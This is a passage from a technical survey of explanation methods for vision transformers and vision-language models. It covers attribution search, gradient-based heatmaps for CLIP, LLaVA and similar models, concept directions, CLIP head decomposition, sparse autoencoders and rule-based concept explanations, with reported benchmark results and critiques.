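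On ViT-Base, the method had a deletion score of 11.1, compared with 14.2 for the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, and it also did best on insertion. However, during fine-tuning the method can keep whichever version of the map does best on a closely related pixel-removal test for that image. The other methods didn't have this advantage.

Such a mask also differs in how it shows redundant parts of the image. In the cat example, keeping one eye preserves a score of 0.85, so the smallest sufficient mask may leave out the other eye. The mask correctly shows that one eye is enough, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores the other.

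Search methods build a ranking of regions directly. Greedy search, the most thorough of them, starts with everything hidden, reveals whichever region raises the score most, and repeats. It can start poorly if two regions are useful only together, because neither looks promising alone. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes two ways to choose the first regions. The "initialization" in the title refers to the start of this search, not to the model's weights.

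The main method, TRACE, divides the image into 64 regions and looks for the best set of eight. There are about 4.4 billion such sets, and TRACE tests at most 160. In each of five rounds, it samples 32 sets, keeps the best seven, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn again. A greedy search then continues from the best set. The other method, CoPAIR, merges the regions into about 16 larger groups and tests them singly and in pairs.

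Gu and colleagues tested three image classifiers and two vision-language models. CLIP ViT-L/14 is the only transformer among the classifiers, and its row below covers a subset of 100 photographs. The vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures.

| Model | Insertion: greedy | Insertion: with TRACE | Deletion: greedy | Deletion: with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.839 | 0.872 | 0.108 | 0.120 |
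| CLIP RN101 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.371 | 0.367 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.484 | 0.469 |

On the full set of correctly classified photographs, TRACE raised CLIP ViT-L/14's insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. CoPAIR did better than TRACE on CLIP RN101, at 0.704. Starting from random regions made greedy search slightly worse, so the choice of regions matters.

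These gains are modest, and they are on the quantity that TRACE maximises, because it picks regions by the score they produce when everything else is hidden. Deletion, which the search did not target, got worse on all three classifiers. For the two vision-language models, a single TRACE mask also corrected 94% and 96% of a set of wrong answers. This shows that some view of the picture usually leads to the right answer, but this kind of search can find it only if the right answer is already known.

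The masks were not very stable. When Gu and colleagues searched for the best four regions of an image, and separately for the best eight, the top four of the eight matched the best four only 43% of the time. Random sampling explains some of this mismatch. We would also expect a mismatch if many different small sets of regions were each sufficient for the prediction, in which case no single set would be the only evidence for it.

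### How direct the evidence is

Gu and colleagues argue that the faithfulness of an explanation should be tested by intervening on the image, because gradient methods do not directly measure how regions affect the output. There are good reasons for the stronger claim that intervention is the only direct evidence of what a model uses. Researchers have to establish separately, usually by hiding pixels, how an attention or relevance map relates to the model's behaviour. If a prediction stays the same when a logo is removed, the logo was not necessary for that prediction, even if a heatmap highlights it.

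But a hiding experiment measures the model's response to a different image. The cat example shows that either eye is sufficient, but not how the model combined them when it saw both. Shapley values divide the credit according to a fairness rule, which doesn't measure the model's computation either. The formula also gives the same total weight to each possible number of visible patches, so about half the weight in each Shapley value goes to images with at least half of their patches hidden.

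Fine-tuning on partial images reduces this problem, but the explanation then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original. The fine-tuned model has learned to estimate, from part of an image, what the original would predict from the whole image. If the original behaves strangely when patches are missing, the fine-tuned model may not, so an auditor interested in that behaviour could miss it.

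There are other ways to intervene besides hiding pixels. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change to the intact image, so it is also direct evidence, though for a narrower question. Jiang and colleagues intervened inside the model, editing a few neurons to move artefact tokens.

The computation required limits all of these methods. Greedy search took about 4,100 runs of CLIP ViT-L/14 per photograph, and TRACE needed about 3,700. At TRACE's rate, explaining 1,000 images would take about 3.7 million runs, which is hard to justify for a backbone the size of DINOv3. ViT-CX needs roughly 130 runs per image and TIS works reasonably well with 128, so they are more practical for an audit. ViT Shapley needs one, but someone must first train an explainer for that particular model. Xie and colleagues object that this training takes a lot of computation on large datasets and that the explainer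 is itself a black box.

An auditor who already suspects a specific cue needs far fewer runs. To check whether a classifier relies on a logo, for example, the auditor runs it twice per image, once with the logo and once without. On a standard ViT, the auditor can remove the logo by dropping the few tokens that cover it.

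## Explaining models that combine images and language

An image classifier has one score for each label, and a heatmap explains one of those scores. CLIP instead outputs a single score for how well a picture matches a caption, so a heatmap shows which parts of the picture raised that score. A generative model such as LLaVA writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own logit, which depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

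Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a dog on a red sofa". It almost certainly needed the picture to produce "dog". But after "a dog", "on" is a likely next word in almost any caption, and the second "a" is mostly determined by grammar. A heatmap for the whole answer has to combine six maps, one for each word, and some of them have little to do with the image. "On" is an especially difficult case because it is easy to predict from the text but also states where the dog is.

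### Tracing a CLIP score back to the image

CLIP turns the image into a vector $F_I$ and the caption into a vector $F_T$. Its score is the cosine similarity

$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}.$$

If the image encoder is a vision transformer, $F_I$ comes from the class token, so explaining $S$ is much like explaining a logit. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts at the last attention layer, where the attention output for the class token is $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, with $a_i$ the token's attention to patch $i$ and $v_i$ the patch's value vector. The gradient $w_c = \partial S/\partial o_c$ measures how fast $S$ rises with the $c$-th number in $o$. To a first approximation, patch $i$ therefore contributes $a_i\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ to $S$.

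The heatmap replaces the attention weight $a_i$ with a looser one:

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big).$$

To compute $\lambda_i$, Zhao and colleagues take the dot products of the class token's query with the patches' keys and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They do this because CLIP's softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches. Leem and Seo replaced the softmax with a sigmoid for a similar reason. As a result, the scores are no longer shares of the similarity, and a patch that received almost no weight from the class token can still score highly.

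To draw the heatmaps, they also run the attention layer with a single head instead of CLIP's usual several, because the multi-head version highlighted the object's surroundings as well as the object. This change deserves more caution, because CLIP may use those surroundings, in which case the cleaner map describes a slightly different model.

The table shows results for a CLIP model with a ViT-Base encoder. The deletion and insertion scores measure classification accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the correct class name as the text. The Pointing Game uses exact object outlines. MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare each patch's own features with the text and use no gradients.

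| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.18 |
| Generic method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.47 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.40 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.58 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_i$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.84 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.89 |

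Most of Grad-ECLIP's advantage here remains without the spatial weight $\lambda_i$, so it seems to come from combining the gradient with the value vectors. The spatial weight matters more for full captions. In a test of finding the right image for a caption, removing it lowered insertion minus deletion from 0.033 to 0.001.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. This is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped, because everyone answered the questions without heatmaps first and practice may explain part of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is also consistent with a one-sided test.

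A bright map for a phrase doesn't mean that every word in the phrase fits the picture. On 60 photographs, the map for an adjective and a noun together was almost the sum of their separate maps, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. When the adjective didn't fit the picture, the similarity was still 0.948. For example, when the phrase was "white horse" and the photograph showed only horses of other colors, the map highlighted those horses.

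### A map for each word in cross-attention models

Grad-ECLIP does not directly apply to models such as ALBEF, which combine image and text in additional layers after the two encoders. These layers use cross-attention, where the queries come from the words and the keys and values come from the image patches.

With six words and 196 patches, each head's cross-attention matrix has six rows and 196 columns. The row for "dog" lists how much that word takes from each patch. The layer uses these weights to average the patches' values into one vector per word. These vectors contain visual information, but six vectors can't be arranged as a 14 by 14 picture. Wall and colleagues point out in their audit of Grad-CAM that only the attention matrix and the image tokens entering the layer have one entry per patch. The image tokens can produce a map for the whole score, and the matrix can produce one for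 each word.

To make a word's map, the method needs a single score $y$, typically the logit for "this text matches this image". With $A^h_{ji}$ for the attention of word $j$ to patch $i$ in head $h$, and $N$ patches, Wall and colleagues write

$$\alpha_{hj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}, \qquad L_j(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{hj}\,A^h_{ji}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM can treat attention heads as channels, multiplying each head's attention map by its average gradient. ALBEF and several later methods instead multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. The resulting maps can differ greatly. Suppose one head gives the word "dog" attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two image patches, with gradients of 1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map. ALBEF's method gives 0.6 and −0.4, and the first patch stays visible after the negative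 value is dropped.

In later layers, the gradients for ordinary words can vanish if the model bases its decision on a class token on the text side. In that case, a variant weights the heads with the class token's gradients and takes the map from the word's own attention row, assuming that a head that matters for the decision also matters for that word. When Wall and colleagues drew word maps for BLIP, another model with cross-attention, the highlighted area changed substantially with both the word and the layer. The choice of layer therefore matters as much as it does for Grad-CAM on a plain ViT. In their audit of 175 papers, 54 explained vision-language models. Eight papers explicitly took their version of Grad-CAM from ALBEF, more than from any other source.

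### GLIMPSE: gradients through every layer

Models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL put the image tokens, the question and the answer into one sequence, which a language model processes with ordinary self-attention. Each new word can attend to everything before it. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, June 2025) proposed a method for explaining a complete answer from such a model.

For each word of the answer, GLIMPSE takes the gradient $g^h$ of that word's logit with respect to every attention matrix $A^h$. It multiplies the two entry by entry and keeps the positive products, $G^h = \text{ReLU}(g^h \odot A^h)$, as in Chefer and colleagues' generic method. That method averages the heads equally. GLIMPSE gives more weight to a head whose attention falls where the positive gradients are:

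$$w^h = \text{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\sum_{ij} G^h_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\text{ReLU}(g^h_{ij})}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the best heads dominate.

The weighted sum of the heads gives one matrix per layer, which GLIMPSE rescales so that each row sums to one. It then adds the layers' effects from the bottom up, weighting each layer by the size of its gradients and by its depth. The depth factor grows by about 22% per layer, so in a model with 64 layers, the last 12 account for about 90% of the total depth weight before the gradient weights are applied. This strong weighting toward late layers is the most important part of the method. Without it, GLIMPSE's maps were negatively correlated with human attention.

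The map for the whole answer is a weighted sum of the word maps $R_t$:

$$\text{map} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t \propto p_t\,a_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to word $t$ and $a_t$ the word's average relevance to the question. Nothing in $\beta_t$ measures whether the word depended on the image. If the model was 95% sure of "on" and 60% sure of "dog", and both related equally to the question, "on" would count about 1.6 times as much. Shen keeps such words deliberately, because they are important for predicting text and "often produce clean and meaningful attribution maps". GLIMPSE can shift the weight of a function word to a related content word, but only when it colours the words of the answer, not in the heatmap.

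Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with heatmaps made by people. GLIMPSE's rank correlation with the human maps was 0.25. The generic method reached 0.17 when restricted to the last 12 layers and −0.15 with all layers. These correlations are modest. Shen reports the settings that scored best, so part of GLIMPSE's lead may come from tuning.

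The faithfulness test measured how likely the model's original answer remained as patches were removed. The table shows results for the 30% of patches that each map ranked highest.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Generic method, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
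| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE clearly beat the other methods, but the human maps beat GLIMPSE, even though the people who made them were not trying to explain the model. A map can therefore do very well on this test without any access to the model. The model may rely on much the same regions as people, with GLIMPSE finding them imperfectly, or maps may score well mainly by covering whatever the question is about, as a person would.

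### DEX-AR: comparing the image with the text

*DEX-AR*, from March 2026, deals more directly with words like "on". For each word, it takes the state of the current position after layer $l$ and applies the model's final output layer to it, as if the network ended there. This gives an early logit for the word the model eventually chose. DEX-AR then differentiates this logit with respect to the same layer's attention matrices, instead of following the gradient through the whole network, and keeps the current word's row.

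The method then filters the attention heads. For each head, it finds the largest gradient over the image tokens, $s_\text{img}$, and the largest over the text tokens, $s_\text{text}$. It weights the head by $\text{ReLU}(s_\text{img} - s_\text{text})$, so heads that are more sensitive to text get zero weight. The word's map is the weighted sum of the image gradients over all heads and layers.

The same comparison gives each word its weight in the map for the whole answer, this time with the largest gradients from any head in any layer:

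$$\delta_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\max_{l,h} s_\text{img} - \max_{l,h} s_\text{text}\Big).$$

Suppose the largest gradients for "dog" are 0.9 on the image and 0.3 on the text, and those for "on" are 0.4 and 0.5. "Dog" gets a weight of 0.6 and "on" gets zero. The second "a" would probably get zero too, which seems right. But the image also affected "on", and the filter removes that evidence because the text affected it slightly more. An auditor could need that evidence for a question such as "Where is the dog?"

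A more basic limitation is that DEX-AR uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. In a single attention layer, that gradient depends on the content of a patch's value vector, not on the patch's attention weight. A patch that received almost no attention can therefore score highly if more attention to it would have made the word more likely.

To test the word filter, the researchers wrote descriptions of Pascal VOC photographs in a fixed pattern, such as "I see a dog as well as a sofa". They compared the weight that LLaVA-1.5's explanations gave to object words and to filler. A signal-to-noise score rose from 9.2 without filters to 16.8 with the head filter, 89.3 with the word filter and 96.1 with both. The word filter therefore works well on phrases like "as well as", which follow almost entirely from the text. The test gives little evidence of how it handles "on",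 which is less clearly filler.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much less predictable the correct answer became. Higher scores are better. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, DEX-AR scored 18.1 with BakLLaVA, a relative of LLaVA, against 13.5 for the runner-up, Integrated Gradients. Its lead was smaller on LLaVA-1.5 (2.31 against 2.17 for raw attention) and negligible on Florence-2. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, several methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 with LLaVA-1.5. By the paper's formula, a model whose predictions didn't change when pixels were removed would score 0.9. The correct answers apparently stayed about as predictable whichever pixels the researchers removed first, so this dataset hardly separates good maps from bad ones.

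The localisation results also depended on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR's maps had a 36% overlap with the objects, compared with 29% for Grad-CAM. On PaliGemma, its maps had about the same overlap as the next-best method's, and only 20% of their total value fell on the objects, compared with 27% for Grad-CAM.

### The Token Activation Map: subtracting earlier words

The third method, from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses no gradients. It adapts the original class activation map by replacing classes with words. The model's output layer has a weight vector for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final features of each image token by the vector for "dog", and dropping negative values, gives a map of where the features resemble "dog".

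Such maps often repeat one another. In one of their examples, the map for "fork" also lit up the area for "plate", a word earlier in the answer. The method therefore builds an interference map $E$, a weighted average of the maps of all earlier words in the question and answer, where words more relevant to the current one count more. It skips earlier copies of the same word. It then subtracts as much of $E$ as fits the current map $A$ best:

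$$A' = \text{ReLU}(A - sE), \qquad s = \arg\min_s \sum_i (A_i - sE_i)^2.$$

Finally, a filter removes isolated specks. It sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and averages them, giving most of the weight to values near the median.

The picture in the running example can be divided into the dog, the edge where it touches the sofa, and the rest of the sofa. Suppose the map for "on" is (3, 2, 0) over these regions and the interference map, mostly from "dog", is (3, 1, 0). The best scale for the interference map is then 1.1, and subtracting the scaled map leaves (−0.3, 0.9, 0). Only the edge has a positive value, which is a sensible explanation of "on".

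The same step can also erase a correct explanation, because it treats overlap with earlier words as interference even when both words depend on the same patches. "Red" and "sofa", for example, describe the same area. If both maps were (0, 1, 3) and "red" supplied the whole interference map, nothing would remain for "sofa". Li and colleagues call this step estimated causal inference, although it involves no intervention on the image or the model.

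They tested seven models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL families. They measured how much the maps for object words overlapped the objects' outlines, and how nearly blank the maps were for function words such as "is" and "the". On COCO captions with Qwen2-VL-2B, the object score was 27.4%, against 21.2% for the unmodified class activation map, and the function-word score was 68.4%, against 51.9%. A score combining the two rose on all seven models, by 5.5 to 11.0 points. Neither measure covers prepositions such as "on", because they have no outline and the test does not count them as function words, since they describe location.

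The scores measure plausibility, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that faithfulness tests don't suit these models, because hiding part of the image changes the text that the model writes. The tests used for GLIMPSE and DEX-AR avoid this problem by fixing the words of the answer and measuring how probable they remain.

A faithfulness test would be particularly useful here because the model doesn't use the final features of the image tokens to write the answer. By that point, the information it uses from those tokens has already passed to the current word's position. The method therefore has the same flaw as Grad-CAM applied to the last block of a ViT with the class token's gradients as weights. The Token Activation Map may still find objects reliably, but there is weaker evidence that it shows why the model wrote a word than there is for GLIMPSE or DEX-AR.

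### Whether a model's own account can replace a heatmap

A generative model can also generate a written explanation of its output, which is easier to produce and read than a heatmap. Text can also include details that a heatmap can't show. For example, a heatmap for "clay court" may cover the ground, but it can't show that the colour mattered and the texture didn't.

But the account is also generated text. A model that has answered "on a sofa" can add "because the dog is lying on the cushions" simply because the sentence fits. Baxter and Germani mention attempts to make vision-language models explain themselves, but note that in other fields, self-explanations have had significant trouble matching the results of more direct computational methods. They report no measurements.

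Some of Shen's examples include both the model's verbal reason and a heatmap. Asked whether people in a boat were going forward or backward, the model answered "backward" and cited the direction of the oars and the splash. GLIMPSE highlighted both. In another example, the model decided that a men's restroom was for everyone "as it includes urinals and sinks". The urinal should have pointed to the right answer, but the heatmap concentrated on the sinks and largely missed it. The heatmap therefore did not fully match the model's stated reason.

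Even the agreement over the boat is weaker evidence than it seems, because GLIMPSE's map covers the whole answer, including the words "oars" and "splash". The model probably had to use the oars to write "oars", whether or not it used them to choose "backward". A fairer test would use only the map for "backward", or hide the oars and check whether the answer changes.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the behaviour under study. Shen found that, in models that allow it, an instruction to locate the important regions before answering can produce more concentrated heatmaps. The explanation then describes a different run from the one an auditor wanted to understand.

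These individual cases don't show how often verbal accounts are faithful, but they suggest that a verbal account shouldn't replace a heatmap as evidence. It is more useful as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by removing what it mentions from the picture.

### What the maps show about invented objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe things that aren't in the image. In one of Shen's examples, a model listing the food in several dishes included noodles, though there were none. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing resembling them. Because the model had given the word a low probability, GLIMPSE gave it little weight in the map for the whole answer. This is reasonable for a summary, but an auditor has to look at the map for the word itself. The weighting also doesn't help when the model gives a high probability to a word for something that isn't there.

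A model can invent a word because it misread part of the picture or because the word followed from the preceding text, as "cushion" might follow "a dog on a red sofa with a". A single heatmap does not separate these causes well. DEX-AR rescales each word's map to run from 0 to 1, so a map of very weak evidence can look as bright as a map of strong evidence. Its word weight $\delta_t$ is more informative, because it should be near zero if the text alone produced the word.

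A model can also find the right object and still answer incorrectly, so a heatmap that covers that object does not guarantee a correct answer. Li and colleagues studied wrong answers to questions that need outside knowledge. In one case, the model correctly located a desert but could not answer a question about a year.

The TRACE search by Gu and colleagues, which hides parts of the picture, gives more direct evidence. It nearly always corrected wrong answers about whether an object was present. Using regions ranked by a Grad-CAM-style method or an optimised mask corrected only 68% to 73% of these answers, even though the researchers tried views of every size along each ranking.

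Ordinary heatmaps therefore often miss a view that would correct the answer. But the results don't establish that TRACE found the patches that caused the hallucination. When the right answer is "no", hiding much of the picture may be enough to make the model give that answer. Testing the same number of random views of the same size would show how much the choice of regions mattered.

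## Explanations by concept, and transformers designed to be explained

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show which feature of a highlighted region the model used. If a heatmap for "dog" correctly shows that the dog's head raised the score, the model may have responded to the fur, the shape of the ears or the collar, and all three would produce much the same map. A model that relies on collars will do badly on dogs without them, but the heatmap won't reveal this. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, add that a highlighted region doesn't show whether the presence or the absence of a feature supported the label. Other properties, such as an object's size, have no particular location to highlight.

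Wan and colleagues distinguish localisation interpretability, which breaks an image into regions, from semantic interpretability, which breaks a prediction into concepts. To go beyond regions, researchers can either look for concepts inside a trained model or change the model so that its workings are easier to understand.

### Concepts as directions

A layer of ViT-Base represents each token as 768 numbers, so a token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Many concept methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Such a direction is easy to find with labelled images. One way is to average the activations for images with the concept and subtract the average for images without it.

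Nolting and colleagues found directions for sex and age in their gorilla model, which had learned only to tell individuals apart. Linear classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.91 on gorillas absent from both the classifiers' training data and the model's fine-tuning data. This shows that the model encodes the information, but it might not use it. To test this, they added the sex direction to every token in one layer, ran the remaining layers, and checked which other gorilla the picture now resembled most. For a significant share of pictures, the match switched to a gorilla of the opposite sex. They discounted cases where the change had pushed the model's output outside its normal range, because a damaged representation can also change the match.

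This approach works only for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled, so an auditor who does not suspect that the collar matters will not look for its direction.

### Describing CLIP's attention heads in words

CLIP offers a shortcut because it places images and sentences in the same space, so every sentence already defines a direction. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe parts of the image encoder. Because of the residual connections, the encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its layers. Each attention layer's contribution is in turn a sum over heads and tokens. Leaving out layer normalisation, token $i$ contributes

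$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

through head $h$ of layer $l$. Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token entering the layer, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ the class token's attention to it, $W^{l,h}$ the head's learned value and output maps, and $P$ the final projection into the shared space. The dot product of $c_{i,l,h}$ with a sentence's vector measures how much this piece moves the output towards that sentence. Adding up the pieces by patch gives a heatmap, and adding them up by head shows what each head contributes.

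To find which parts matter, the researchers first replaced contributions with their averages over ImageNet. Doing this for all the MLPs in a ViT-Large lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had much direct effect, which left 64 heads to describe. For each head, the algorithm searches a pool of 3,498 sentences for the one whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction and repeats. With each head's output reduced to the directions of 60 sentences, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy.

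Some heads had a clear theme. One head's top sentences described shapes, such as "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", while other heads' sentences were about colours, numbers of objects or places. The researchers used these themes to improve CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify a water bird shown on land. When the researchers replaced the contributions of the heads about places with their averages, ViT-Large's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%.

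Part of that gain did not depend on the descriptions, since removing ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Removing the place heads helped much less on the larger ViT-Huge, where accuracy rose from 37.2% to 43.3%.

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role and that they studied only direct contributions, which makes an early layer that shapes the output through later layers seem unimportant. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes another limitation: CLIP has few heads for the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers, but notes that the simple sum doesn't directly apply to designs with window or grid attention.

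### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find units smaller than an attention head. This small network learns to represent a trained model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. The usual reason for using one is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

In the version used by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the features $f(x)$ of an activation $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$ are

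$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_\text{enc}(x - b_\text{dec}) + b_\text{enc}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_\text{dec}\,f(x) + b_\text{dec}.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of $W_\text{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder might reconstruct a token on a bird's wing as 3 times a "blue feathers" direction plus 1 times a "wing edge" direction. People usually choose these names by looking at the image patches where each feature is strongest.

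Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the eleventh layer of a CLIP model and of DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu. Another responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The researchers found no equivalent features in DINOv2 and concluded that learning from captions gives CLIP more abstract concepts.

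They test a feature by switching it off. They encode an activation, record the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat x$, change the value of feature $k$ from $f_k$ to $f_k'$, decode the result, and add $e$ back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, so the new activation is

$$x' = x + (f_k' - f_k)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. The autoencoder's errors therefore don't disturb the test. When they suppressed "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed "sand" in DINOv2, a segmentation head relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" and "water", and left the rest of the picture largely unchanged.

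These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such tests succeed, but they provide a kind of evidence that a heatmap lacks. The change in the prediction shows that the model uses the direction. Which bird the model chooses instead supports the direction's name, since a model that has lost "blue" should choose a similar bird that isn't blue.

*From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) turns the changed activations back into an image, so a researcher can see what the feature added or removed. It also traces which features in the patch tokens support each feature in the class token. This matters because changes to patch features often have no direct connection to the prediction.

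### Whether the names are right

The patch where a feature is strongest may not be what caused it, because attention mixes information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, apply heatmap methods to features, treating a feature's value as the output to explain. One CLIP feature looked like a detector of open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Inserting patches chosen with these heatmaps into an image restored or suppressed a feature better than inserting the patches where it was strongest.

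In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand such features in six vision transformers. They trained an autoencoder on each model's final features and selected those that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, with RISE heatmaps, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people.

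In the table, chance is 50 for the clicks and 0.19 for the CLIP score, which measures how well each description fitted the images. A language model scored how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Model | Clicks | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-Small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-Base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
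| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised model of the same size on the first three measures. People felt most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and produced the least agreement, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a name is right.

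The comparison may favour the supervised models, because it used ImageNet both to train the autoencoders and to choose the features, and supervised models usually learn ImageNet's labels. A foundation model's features for other kinds of image might be just as clear. The study also concludes that interpretability is largely unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to support that. All six correlations between interpretability and classification or segmentation accuracy were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but with so few models a moderate trade-off could easily go undetected.

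Features confined to small regions were the easiest to understand. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on the clicks. This suggests that developers could make foundation models easier to explain without adding concepts by hand.

### Whether a second run finds the same features

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce two different sets of features. For autoencoders trained on DINOv2 that differed only in random seed, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper proposes building each direction from a weighted average of typical activations, which made the features much more stable.

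Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that most of this stability came from starting every run with the same directions. On DINOv2, the distance between the features of two runs, where 0 means identical, was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.243 for the archetypal version. Ordinary autoencoders with the shared start reached 0.068, so the added constraint made the features less stable. The vision experiment used only pictures of rabbits, but an experiment on a language model gave the same ordering.

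Using the same starting point makes results repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the features reflect real structure in the model. Two auditors who each choose their own starting point may still describe the same backbone with different sets of features.

Instability weakens some claims more than others. If suppressing a direction changes the model's prediction from blue jay to nutcracker, the model responds to that direction, whether or not another run would have found it. But the claim that DINOv2 has no concept of Brazil rests on a search through one autoencoder's features, and another run might have found a feature for Brazil. For the same reason, a list of features can't serve as a complete inventory of what a model uses.

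### Explanations in an expert's vocabulary

FLUENT, a method by Mirhaji and colleagues, starts from the user's concepts instead of the model's. For a bee classifier, experts list visible concepts, such as a green head or a fuzzy body, and write rules that define each kind of bee by the concepts it has and lacks. FLUENT trains a simple predictor for each concept on features from a pretrained backbone, then estimates how often these predictors and the classifier make mistakes.

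For a new image, each rule gets a score. If a rule requires all of its conditions, the score is

$$w(r) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell_r)\prod_{i \in r}\Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i).$$

The first factor is the probability that the classifier gives its current label, $\hat\ell$, to a true member of the rule's class, $\ell_r$. For each concept in the rule, $\Pr(c_i)$ is how often the concept is in the required state (present or absent), and $\Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)$ is how often the predictor gives its current answer when the concept is in that state. If a rule can be satisfied in several ways, FLUENT adds up their scores.

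Suppose the rule for a sweat bee is "green head and no fuzzy body", and the outputs of the classifier and the concept predictors both match it. The classifier recognises 90% of sweat bees, and the predictors recognise 90% of green heads and 80% of non-fuzzy bodies. Of all bees, 30% have green heads and 50% have non-fuzzy bodies. The score is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.3) × (0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.097. If the only other rule scores 0.003, FLUENT selects the sweat-bee rule with a confidence of 97%. Each extra concept multiplies the score by a number below one, so the method can favour shorter rules.

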